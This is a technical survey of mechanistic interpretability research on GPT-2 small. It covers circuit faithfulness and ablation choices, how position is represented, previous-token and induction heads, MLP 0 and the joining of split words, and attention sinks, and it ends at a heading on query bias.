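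This test shows what a head writes if it attends to "Monday", but not why it would attend there. Their most detailed results, on features shared by numbers with the same last digit, come from another model, Pythia-1.4B. Bailey's tracker has rough notes on how GPT-2 small continues sequences. They concern Head 9.1, which is also part of the greater-than circuit, so one head may serve both tasks.

The evidence on negation is weaker. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation such as "not" or "never", and checked whether it made the original continuation more or less likely. GPT-2 small often fails this test. In sentences about capitals and about what people like, negation made the continuation less likely in every pair, which they counted as a failure to register the negation.

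Patching pointed to a few heads in layers 4 to 6, chiefly 5.11 and 4.4. On an outside set of 360 pairs, ablating the chosen heads moved the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, a change of less than 1% in the ratio of the two probabilities. On the study's own sentences, the score had moved in the opposite direction. These heads influence the score, but the results don't explain how the model handles "not".

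### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's score depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only one connection;
- what to put in its place;
- which token positions to change;
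- whether to spoil a good run or repair a bad one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Small changes that looked harmless could alter the scores considerably.

Wang and colleagues tested the name circuit by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with averages over sentences built from the same template. Those averages keep the grammar and the information that a name should come next, so the circuit had to pick the right name but didn't have to work out that a name was due. Setting the outputs to zero would have removed both kinds of information and made the test harder. They also drew the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads, so any connection between two circuit heads stayed intact, even if it was missing from the diagram.

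Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. The 87% for names and the 89% for years come from different procedures, so they can't be compared to judge which circuit is closer to complete.

### Why "the keys" causes trouble

A high average can also hide failures on particular prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

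They looked for a cause with a sparse autoencoder for the input to layer 8. The feature most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts and on only three of the 239 successful ones. An obvious explanation was that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names. Three controls undermined it:

- Removing the feature from the stream didn't help. Accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
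- A simple classifier predicted failure equally well from the raw 768 numbers. It ranked a failed prompt above a successful one 92.9% of the time, against 92.7% with the 100 most relevant features.
- Over five random sets of prompts, the failure rate on the keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but this feature was the strongest correlate in only one set.

The cause of the failures is unknown. It may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features. The failures also don't necessarily show that the name circuit fails. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a prompt as correct only if the first word generated was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the two names with each other. If the model continued "gave the keys to" with "the", the prompt would count as a failure even if " Mary" still had a higher logit than " John". Because the scoring differs, the overall accuracy of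 79.7% isn't comparable with the earlier 99.3%.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

The name circuit was traced in one set of weights, and another model might do the task differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. In each model, they chose the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

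The two prompts in a pair repeat different names and so have different answers. At the last token, the researchers replaced the outputs of a subset of heads with their outputs from the other prompt. A subset was sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other five models needed two, although all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. A search over all 144 heads found no sufficient pair in GPT-2 small and exactly one in each of the other models.

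Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, but three can be enough here because the experiment changed outputs only at the last token. Other heads had already detected the repeated name earlier in the sentence. The result therefore gives only the number of heads needed to switch the answer, since computing it also requires those earlier heads.

The seed alone doesn't explain the difference between three heads and two. All five seed models needed the same number, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately. Ten training runs of another model, Pythia-160m, are better evidence of how the seed affects the number of heads needed. They too differed only in their seeds, and all were at least 91% accurate on the task. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest set that He and colleagues found had five heads.

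A circuit may also survive in some closely related models and not in others. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, studied DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2 chose the right name only 35.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2 small. On the years task it reached 87.3%, compared with 94.0%, and its Head 4.1 closely matched GPT-2 small's Head 9.1.

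### How many parts appear in a circuit

Together, the circuits above name 34 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 24%.

| Behaviour | Heads named | Heads not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| Names (IOI) | 26 | 26 |
| Later years | 7 | 5.1, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Induction, usual list | 5 | 7.2 |
| Negation, main heads | 2 | 4.4, 5.11 |

Circuits for other tasks would add more, so 34 is a minimum. The number of neurons depends on whether one counts whole layers or only the main contributors. The greater-than circuit includes four whole MLP layers, which hold 12,288 neurons, a third of the model's 36,864. But Hanna and colleagues singled out only ten neurons in layer 10 as its main contributors, or 0.03% of the total.

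Wang and colleagues measured 87% faithfulness by running the circuit's heads with their real weights and ablating the other heads. The circuit's heads, together with the MLP blocks, therefore preserve most of the preference for the right name, but the score doesn't test the descriptions of what each head does. It would have been the same if every label in their table had been wrong. The descriptions rest on separate experiments, which are thorough for the name movers and thin for others. For example, Wang and colleagues didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second " John".

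Heads 5.5 and 6.9 contribute to all three main behaviours. They continue repeated sequences, help mark a repeated name, and pass on the start year in sentences about wars. All three roles could follow from a single rule of attending to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one, but Wang and colleagues left out the weight analysis that could help confirm this.

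## How the model represents and uses position

To continue a repeated sequence, an attention head has to find the token that came directly after an earlier one. The attention score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so if those vectors contained no information about order, shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the head's output. GPT-2 small provides this information by adding one of 1,024 learned position vectors to each token embedding.

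### A helix with irregular ends

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted the positional embeddings along the three directions in which they vary most, which hold about 90% of the variance. The embeddings form a helix in these directions, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. The token embeddings lie mostly outside these three directions, so the model can add a position to a token without the two interfering much.

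The helix is irregular at both ends. Yedidia left the first position out of the plots because its vector is always an outlier, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) links that vector to the attention many heads give the first token. The last position is also an outlier, which Yedidia couldn't explain. The first 100 or so vectors are further apart than the rest and lie partly along other directions. The other 924 form a cleaner helix on their own.

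No one knows why training arranged GPT-2 Small's position vectors in a helix. Yedidia found a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models, all but OpenAI's largest. Among other models with learned position vectors, OPT-350M has a periodic pattern in its vectors like GPT-2's, but the smaller OPT-125M doesn't.

One suggestion is that the position vectors lie along a coil because of LayerNorm. A straight line with 1,024 well-separated points would have to be long, and the vectors at its ends would be so large that the token embeddings would contribute little once LayerNorm had rescaled the sum. A coil keeps the points apart without making any vector very long. Gibson (2025) found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this suggestion but doesn't show that it is the reason.

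### How a head could look back one step

Before layer 0, the stream at position i is tᵢ + pᵢ, the token's embedding plus the position's vector. Leaving out biases and LayerNorm, and writing M for W_QᵀW_K, the score between positions i and j has four terms:

qᵢ·kⱼ = tᵢᵀMtⱼ + tᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMtⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

The last term involves only the two positions. If the positions are represented on a circle, this term can depend only on the distance between them. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) describes the same property in the fixed sine and cosine vectors of the original transformer.

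Suppose, for example, that each position is a point on a circle and each step turns it by 30°, so that pᵢ = (cos 30°i, sin 30°i). A head at position 3 needs to attend to position 2. If M leaves the vectors alone, the score is their dot product, which is highest for position 3 itself. If M instead turns the query back by 30°, p₃ = (0, 1) becomes (0.50, 0.87), which is p₂:

| Position j | Vector pⱼ | Score without rotation | Score with the query turned back 30° |
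|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.87 |

The score is now cos(30° × (i − 1 − j)), so the same rotation finds the previous token from any position. Rotating by N steps would find the token N places back. A circle repeats every 12 positions, which makes positions 2 and 14 identical, but a helix separates them along its axis.

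The scheme separates neighbouring positions only weakly. Position 2 scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours. Multiplying all the scores by 20 would give it 88% of the attention, which is good enough. But if a full turn took 360 positions, one step would be 1°, the difference would shrink to 0.00015, and the multiplier would have to be nearly 900 times larger. Any stray contribution from the tokens would then outweigh the difference in score between positions.

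### What previous-token heads do instead

Experiments in August 2023 showed that GPT-2 small doesn't rely on a distinct vector for each position to find the previous token. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same vector, so a head can't use those vectors to tell which of the ten came just before the current token. Yet the main previous-token heads (2.2, 3.3 and 4.11) attended almost exactly as before, and the model still completed, with over 99% confidence, a prompt that depended on word order. Performance began to break down only when the groups reached about 50 to 100 positions.

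Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives the model another source of information about token order. At the 20th position, a head that spreads its attention evenly puts 1/20 of it on the first token, and at the 21st it puts 1/21 there. Its output therefore changes slightly from one position to the next, even if the position vectors don't.

To see what position looks like after the early layers, the experimenter fed the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average residual stream. The remainder could depend only on position, and it was nearly the same for any choice of token. At layer 2 it formed another helix, in almost the same three dimensions as the first (the angles between the two spaces were 8° to 10°), but each position was at a different point than on the first helix. Averaging this newer signal over groups of ten positions did ruin Head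 2.2's attention pattern.

Head 2.2 uses the helix more crudely than the rotation scheme does. Its query points along the curve in the direction of later positions, so the score rises with each step. With 1° steps, the difference in score between neighbouring positions is about 115 times larger than when the query points at the target. The head cannot attend to later tokens, so the current token would score highest, but the head also gives a low score to any token identical to the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

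In an example with invented numbers, the attention score rises by 1 per position and falls by 3 for any token that matches the current one. Without this penalty, the head would put 63% of its attention on the current token. The penalty reduces that to 8%, and the previous token gets 58%. The mechanism also predicts that the head will fail on repeated tokens. In "very very", the penalty applies to both copies, and the previous token's share falls to 6%. Repeated tokens do disturb the real heads in this way.

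Head 4.11 is much more precise. By one measure, it favours the previous token about a hundredfold, compared with about twofold for Head 3.3. Its scores peak at the previous token, whereas the earlier heads' scores dip at the current one. Averaging the position signal just before Head 4.11 did little damage, which suggests that the head combines information that at least six earlier heads (1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7) have moved from each token to the next. Preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 broke Head 4.11's pattern.

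That test shows that Head 4.11 depends on earlier attention, but not what the earlier heads pass on. It might be the previous token's position, its identity or a mixture. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* partly answers this. SAEs trained on the head's queries and keys found features that each cover about 10 to 20 positions, and the attention pattern rebuilt from them still focused on the previous token. In a two-layer model, the same method found features for single positions, which matched up one position apart, as the simple account requires. Problem 2.26 in Bailey's tracker is to derive the match from the weights, which the paper does not do for Head 4.11.

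### Position preferences in other heads

The model's sharpest use of position is attending to the previous token, but it also uses position in less sharp ways. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other distance, though often by a small margin.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* separates the effect of position from that of content. It averages each head's keys at each position over about 500 web texts, so that differences in content largely cancel. If Pⱼ is the average key at position j, the kernel for a query q is:

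posⱼ = softmax(q·Pⱼ / 8)

A head's positional kernel is how it would spread its attention if every position held equally relevant content. The kernels come in three shapes. In layer 0, Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 attend most to the last few tokens, 0.5 and 0.11 attend close to uniformly, and the other seven attend slowly less with distance. The shapes change little from one query to another and mostly shift with the query's position, so these heads use relative position even though the model's position embeddings are absolute.

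The kernels also separate heads that otherwise look alike. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.1 and 0.10 attend more to nearby copies, while 0.5 attends to near and distant copies about equally. Wang and colleagues found 0.1 and 0.10 in the name circuit, where the two mentions of a name are close together.

Layers 2 to 4 have many local heads, which might be extracting short phrases or grammar. In layer 1, many heads average broadly over the text, mostly regardless of content. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, looked for heads whose output departs from what the tokens alone would predict on average. They list five heads that re-encode the current token's position, four in layer 1 (1.2, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.10) and one in layer 2 (2.7). Both results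 fit the idea that early heads build the second position signal, though neither shows which heads are necessary for it.

### Neurons and features for position

Some MLP neurons respond to position almost regardless of the text. Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, first noticed them in OPT models, as neurons that were active only on the first few tokens. They then measured how much knowing the position tells one about whether a neuron is active. If fr is how often the neuron is active overall, frₚ how often at position p, and T the number of positions, the measure is:

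I = (1/T) Σₚ [frₚ ln(frₚ/fr) + (1 − frₚ) ln((1 − frₚ)/(1 − fr))]

A neuron was classified as positional if the mutual information between its position and whether it was active exceeded 0.05 nats. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that is active 55% of the time in the first half and 45% in the second scores 0.005, so the threshold excludes neurons whose activity depends this weakly on position.

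Gurnee and colleagues (2024) applied the test to GPT-2 models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* and found positional neurons concentrated in layers 0 to 2. The examples they show come from GPT-2 medium. They point out that such neurons seem redundant, since training could have put the same information directly into the position vectors. The neurons might help turn the first helix into the second, but checking this would require an ablation test.

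Positional features are easiest to study before layer 0, where the residual stream is a token embedding plus a position vector and researchers can generate every possible combination. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) studied them there using an SAE with 24,576 features. About 50 of these features respond to position, and they are almost entirely separate from those that respond to tokens. The first few positions have their own features, while each later feature covers a range of positions.

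Labels such as "around position 60" are accurate, but even fifty of them don't show that the positions form a helix, or that an attention head could move along it. The SAE also fails on texts longer than the 128 tokens it was trained on. It treats late positions as early ones and activates token features on the wrong tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" activated on "leep".

### Position after the first layers

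In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran GPT-2 on 128 passages from old books and found that position also forms a helix in the middle layers, spread over more than three dimensions. They call their model GPT-2 Large, but they count 12 layers, which matches GPT-2 Small. Their finding doesn't show that any later head uses the helix.

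Later heads may depend more on relative position. The name circuit's position signal seems to be relative, since it still works when copied between sentence templates that put the names in different places. Nanda suggests in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* that the model builds what he calls emergent positional embeddings, such as "second name in the sentence" or "third sentence in the paragraph".

Such a signal depends on content, because the model has to recognise a name before it can count names. The kernel method separates position from content by averaging over texts, so it would average away much of this signal. *Positional kernels* describes its results as only a rough guide in later layers. The other method repeats one token 1,024 times, so its input has no names or sentences to count. Neither method therefore explains how the model combines position with content.

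The model may also represent ordinary position in its late layers. The SAE experiments on attention heads included Head 9.9, which copies the name. The fourth and fifth strongest features in its query at the final " to" looked positional. These were brief notes with no ablation, so the head could use these features, or they could be left over from earlier layers.

### Finding the token after an earlier match

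In "Harry Potter met Harry", an induction head could find " Potter" either by the label an earlier head left there or by position arithmetic. If the first " Harry" is at position 1 on the 30° circle, position arithmetic would rotate the copied p₁ forward by 30° to get p₂, the position of " Potter".

The illustrated guide *Induction heads* says that position arithmetic seems to develop less easily, because the model has to move positions between tokens and then calculate with them. An induction head that used position alone would also need more precision than the previous-token heads need. Head 2.2 can find the previous token by favouring later positions, because it can't attend to anything after the current token. This wouldn't work for finding " Potter", because there may be hundreds of tokens between it and the second " Harry", and a score that kept rising with position would favour all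 of them over " Potter".

Most of the direct evidence in GPT-2 small favours labels. In Head 5.1, the SAE experiments found query features that represent "the current token is X" and key features that represent "the previous token is X". But these features are incomplete. Rebuilding the head's attention from them reduced its weight on the correct token from 0.63 to 0.13.

An intervention on Head 4.11 supports the same conclusion. In one prompt, " turtle" had followed " ninja", and the model gave " turtle" a probability of 99% after the next " ninja". The experimenter changed where Head 4.11 attended, so that it would label " pirate" as the token after " ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave " pirate" 65% and " turtle" 26%. Without the doubling, little changed, possibly because induction heads also use labels from the earlier previous-token heads.

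*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that, even in a much smaller model, the simple label account explained only 35% of the loss. A broader account, in which information arrives by more routes, explained 89%. *Some common confusion about induction heads* adds that an induction head might match longer phrases instead of a single earlier token.

A model's weights can narrow down the routes that position information might take. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) scored how closely each component's output aligns with what each later component reads, and recovered the known induction circuits from the strongest links between heads. Deleting a two-dimensional part of the residual stream identified from these scores removed 82–96% of the induction ability in six models, the smallest with 124 million parameters. The scores show which heads can communicate,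 but not whether a strong link carries a token's identity or its position.

Nanda's problem 2.1, which *Circuits in the wild* still lists without an answer, is worded as if GPT-2 small contains induction heads that use position arithmetic, but none of these experiments identifies one. A direct test would change only the position copied to the second " Harry", leave every "I follow X" label unchanged, and check whether an induction head's attention moved by the same number of tokens.

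## The early MLP layers and the building of words from tokens

When an induction head matches one " Harry" with another, it uses a representation of " Harry" that layer 0 has already changed from the raw embedding. Researchers make two claims about this change. The extended-embedding claim is that MLP 0, the MLP block of layer 0, depends mainly on the current token, so its output can be treated as part of that token's embedding. The detokenization claim is that the early layers combine the pieces of a split word, or the words of a fixed phrase, into one representation of the whole. Both can be true of the early layers, but they conflict over the role of MLP 0, because the more its output depends on the current token alone, the less it can do to combine that token with its neighbours.

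### MLP 0 as part of the embedding

Write tᵢ for the token embedding at position i, pᵢ for the position vector and aᵢ for the output of layer 0's attention. The stream that leaves layer 0 is:

xᵢ = tᵢ + pᵢ + aᵢ + MLP₀(LN(tᵢ + pᵢ + aᵢ))

The extended embedding keeps only what depends on the token:

E(t) = t + MLP₀(LN(t))

This gives each of the 50,257 tokens one vector, regardless of the token's position. The vector is a good substitute for xᵢ only if position and attention have little effect at this stage. This is not true at the first position, where the position vector is unusually large.

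In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) drop t as well and call the remaining MLP term the effective embedding. When they subtracted the token embedding from GPT-2 small's stream just after MLP 0, the loss on 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. So on average, later layers need nothing from the raw embedding that layer 0 hasn't already written into the stream in another form.

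Ablating MLP 0, by contrast, ruins the model. On the name task, Wang and colleagues could remove any single later MLP block with little effect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found a similar contrast for whole layers on a million tokens of text, in models that included GPT-2 small. Deleting a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour left the models with 72–95% of their original accuracy. Doing the same to the first layer made them spread their probability over a great many tokens and left them close to useless. Lad and colleagues concluded that the first layer is an extension of the embedding.

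These ablations show how much depends on layer 0, but they don't show that it processes each token separately. Removing a layer that combined information from neighbouring tokens could do just as much damage. Lad and colleagues also removed the layer's attention heads, not just its MLP.

Head 10.7 lowers the logits of tokens that the model is about to repeat, so it has to recognise them at their earlier positions. In cases where the head was especially useful, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of its key input that lies along the effective embedding. Its attention to the relevant tokens, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The effective embedding therefore captures part of what this head uses to identify a token, but leaves out a good deal.

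### Why the model might need to rewrite its tokens

The usual explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output. If a token's embedding went straight to the output step, the token with the highest logit would nearly always be that same token. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the logit of " States" after " United" would be the dot product of their two embeddings, which is also the logit of " United" after " States", so no choice of embeddings could make one order likely and the other unlikely. In setting problem 2.28, Nanda guessed, without having tested it, that MLP 0 converts tokens from a form suited to the output into one suited to the later layers.

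There is some evidence that sharing one table between input and output hurts the model's predictions. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* examines the 30 or so coordinates of the residual stream that carry the most information about position. Setting the token embeddings to zero in those coordinates, on the input side only, lowered the loss. Training could not have made this change without also altering the output table. The suggested explanation is that token information in those coordinates interferes with position at the input but is useful at the output.

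Sharing one table between input and output can't be the whole reason the first layer is important, though. Pythia models have separate input and output tables, and Lad and colleagues found that these models break in the same way without their first layer.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) offer another account of MLP 0, that much of what it adds is a first guess at the next token. They searched several models, including GPT-2 small, for a small set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They kept the embeddings and LayerNorms and set all other weights outside the set to zero. In GPT-2 small, the best set's token-by-token losses correlated at 0.979 with those of simple token-pair statistics, compared with 0.624 for the full model. About ten million weights were enough, and the first MLP layer held the largest share of them. Deleting these weights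 left the models repeating a single frequent token, while deleting the same number of random weights from the same blocks had almost no effect.

On this account, MLP 0 responds to " United" partly by making " States" a more likely next token. This effect depends only on the current token, so it's compatible with the formula for the extended embedding, but it gives the output a different meaning. The concentration in the first MLP layer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chang and Bergen also found it in networks with random weights. It may come from the architecture as much as from anything the model learned.

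### Following a split name

GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", and "Michael Jackson" is also two tokens. To represent either as a whole, the model has to move information from the earlier token to the later one and combine the two there.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling et al., 2025) examines how GPT-2 small could start building words from tokens, using only the weights of layer 0. It ranks all 50,257 tokens by the token-to-token term of each attention score. When the current token is "iens", Head 0.7 gives its highest score to " sap", followed by "Al", as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Head 0.7 also gives higher scores to nearby tokens, so it attends most to a token that is both close and likely to combine with the current one. It also tends to give higher scores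 to rare tokens, whatever the current token is.

Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token scores picked out the tokens that often come just before the current one in web text. A score of 0.5 is chance. Head 0.7 scored 0.88, Head 0.11 scored 0.81 and Head 0.6 scored 0.79, while Head 0.5, which attends to copies of the current token, scored 0.29. The measure counts common pairs like " of the" as well as pairs that form a word, like " sapiens", so a high score shows that a head favours common pairs, only some of which need joining. Kamoda and colleagues also leave open how the model turns off this attention for words that are already a single token.

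Attention alone can't identify the person a name refers to. " Jackson" has at least three likely first names, so the model must detect " Michael" and " Jackson" together to identify Michael Jackson. Detecting a combination requires a non-linear step, which the MLP blocks can provide.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that detect compounds in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compounds whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They trained classifiers that used only a few neurons to distinguish each compound from word pairs that shared only one of its words. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three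 such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

The sum can identify a phrase because the neurons' other triggers differ. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security" and on a hundred other phrases, and the three lists of other phrases don't overlap. No single neuron's activation identifies "social security", but the sum is 6 for that phrase and 2 for each of the others. A few thousand neurons could represent far more phrases this way than if each phrase had its own neuron.

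Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia rather than GPT-2. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so its first MLP depends only on the current token and can't begin joining tokens into words. In GPT-2, MLP 0 runs after the layer 0 heads, so it could already combine "iens" with what Head 0.7 brought from " sap".

### The stages-of-inference account

Lad and colleagues put detokenization first in a sequence of four stages that they propose for language models in general:

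1. Detokenization: early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up more abstract information about the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many components together turn that information into candidate next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove what is no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities.

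Lad and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say that the stages overlap. Their evidence for the first stage is that deleting the first layer damages the model, and that early layers give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. In GPT-2 small, though, some of that local attention comes from previous-token heads such as 2.2 and 3.3, which also serve induction. The clearest word-joining head they show is in Pythia 2.8B. In four-token words, its attention from the last token goes mostly to the first.

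Two other studies examined the activations at the last piece of a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole word from these activations in the early to middle layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that information about the preceding pieces fades from the same position in the early layers. Both results fit a model that replaces the pieces with the whole word, but neither shows that later layers use the whole word. Showing that would require an intervention.

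### A test with artificially split words

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, ran such a test on 12 models, including GPT-2 Large and XL but not GPT-2 small. They took words that are normally one token, such as " poor", and fed them in as two, " po" and "or". They then compared the late activation at "or" with the intact word's. A close match means the model has rebuilt the word. The models fail badly on some splits. Given " advance" and "d" in place of " advanced", Llama-2-7B continued with "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

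To find which components join the pieces of a split word, researchers paired a split that worked with one that failed. " poor" and " error" can both be split so that the last piece is "or", so their activations at that position differ only through what attention brings from the first piece. In Llama-2-7B, copying layer 1's attention output from the " poor" run into the " error" run closed 53% of the gap to a fully rebuilt " poor". For pairs that shared their first piece, such as " folder" and " food", copying attention output did almost nothing, while copying layer 1's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last. A control with ordinary pairs like "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

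All 12 models showed this division of work, but the number of layers it took varied greatly. The table gives the share of the gap closed by copying the whole residual stream at the last piece after layer 1, and the first layer at which copying it closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position method | Layers | After layer 1, two pieces | 80%, two pieces | 80%, three pieces | 80%, four pieces |
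|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Learned vectors | 36 | 2.3% | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors | 48 | 2.3% | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned vectors | 24 | 4.0% | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
| GPT-J 6B | Relative | 28 | 82.8% | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Relative | 32 | 60.5% | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the tokenizer doesn't explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned position vectors first have to identify the previous token, though they haven't tested this. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 depends on earlier heads, which fits this suggestion.

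The figures for the larger GPT-2 models fit less well with the suggestion by Kamoda and colleagues that layer 0 of GPT-2 small may contain the main mechanism. Head 0.7 may well attend to the right piece in layer 0 while the model takes several more layers to build the word. The number of extra layers is hard to guess. Layer 7 of GPT-2 Large is proportionally about as deep as layer 2 of GPT-2 small, but GPT-2 XL also needed until layer 7 despite having 12 more layers than Large. If the absolute number of layers matters, GPT-2 small would still be joining words in layer 7, past its middle.

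Researchers also disagree about how the MLP helps build words. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter reject a simple lookup because, when they scaled the output of Llama's layer 1 MLP from zero to normal strength, the match with the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and the match would rise just as smoothly if the output came from a lookup, so this experiment doesn't rule one out.

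The method also works only for words that have a single-token version to compare with. Rare words and most names don't have one, and they are the cases where the model most needs to join tokens.

### What the two labels leave out

The term "extended embedding" describes where a vector comes from and what it depends on, but not what MLP 0 adds for any particular token. Anyone can compute MLP 0's outputs for all 50,257 tokens, a total of 38.6 million numbers, but those numbers wouldn't explain why " Harry" and " Mary" get different vectors. MLP 0 has about one neuron for every 16 tokens, so tokens must share neurons, and some rules may cover groups of tokens, such as first names or word endings. None of the studies above works out any such rules for GPT-2 small.

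The label may also set the boundary at the wrong layer. McDougall and colleagues repeated their test on Head 10.7 with a different substitute. To produce it, they ran all the layers before the head but let each token attend only to itself and the first position. The median loss of attention fell from 0.09 to 0.06, which suggests that the layers after MLP 0 keep adding information that depends only on the current token.

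Layers 1 to 3 contain 36 heads and 9,216 MLP neurons. Some of the heads build the second position signal, find the previous token or detect repeats. It is much less clear what the MLP neurons do. In "After John and Mary went to the store", " store" is a single token, so there are no pieces to join, yet all three MLP blocks add something to the residual stream at that position. They might be recording that the store is a place, that the word ends a clause or that two people went there. None of these would be detokenization, and only the first could be inferred from the token alone.

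An experiment could measure how much of this work falls outside both claims. It would run the model on ordinary text and replace only the outputs of MLPs 1 to 3, leaving the heads' outputs as they are. The first run would use each MLP's average output. The second would use the output the MLP gives when tokens can attend only to themselves and the first position. The third would also let tokens attend to earlier pieces of the same word or fixed phrase. Suppose the intact model's loss is 3.12 and the three runs give 4.12, 3.62 and 3.52. The current token would then account for 0.50 of the 1.00 nats that these MLPs contribute, and joining pieces of words and phrases would account for another 0.10. The remaining 0.40 would come from work that neither claim describes. Comparing the losses token by token would show where in the text that work matters.

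Applying the same substitutions to MLP 0 would test the extended embedding directly. Nanda proposed a simpler version for names, averaging MLP 0's output on " John" over many prompts and substituting the average for the real output. If the name circuit still worked, MLP 0 would be giving it little beyond the token's identity.

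## Why attention heads look at the first token

Many of GPT-2 small's heads put most of their attention on the first position, whatever token is there. Researchers call this an attention sink.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much attention heads in GPT-2 small give the first token in sentences from Wikipedia. On average, the first token received 57% of attention, and some heads gave it more than 97%. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive 14% in a 28-token sentence, which is about the average length in their sample. Heads in the earliest layers gave it little attention. Vig and Belinkov suspected that the other heads attend to the first token when nothing relevant appears elsewhere. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their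 analysis.

### Massive activations

The residual stream at the first position contains a few very large numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median size in its layer. Some models also have them at full stops or line breaks, but GPT-2 has them only at the first position. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) reports that coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 there in GPT-2 small, while activations at later positions are typically a hundred times smaller.

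LayerNorm shrinks the large coordinate, but it also shrinks the others almost to zero. If coordinate 447 is 3,000 and the other 767 lie between −5 and 5, the standard deviation is about 108. Dividing by it turns the 3,000 into about 28 and leaves every other coordinate within 0.1 of zero. The heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first position in every text, whichever token is there.

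### How the query bias produces the sink

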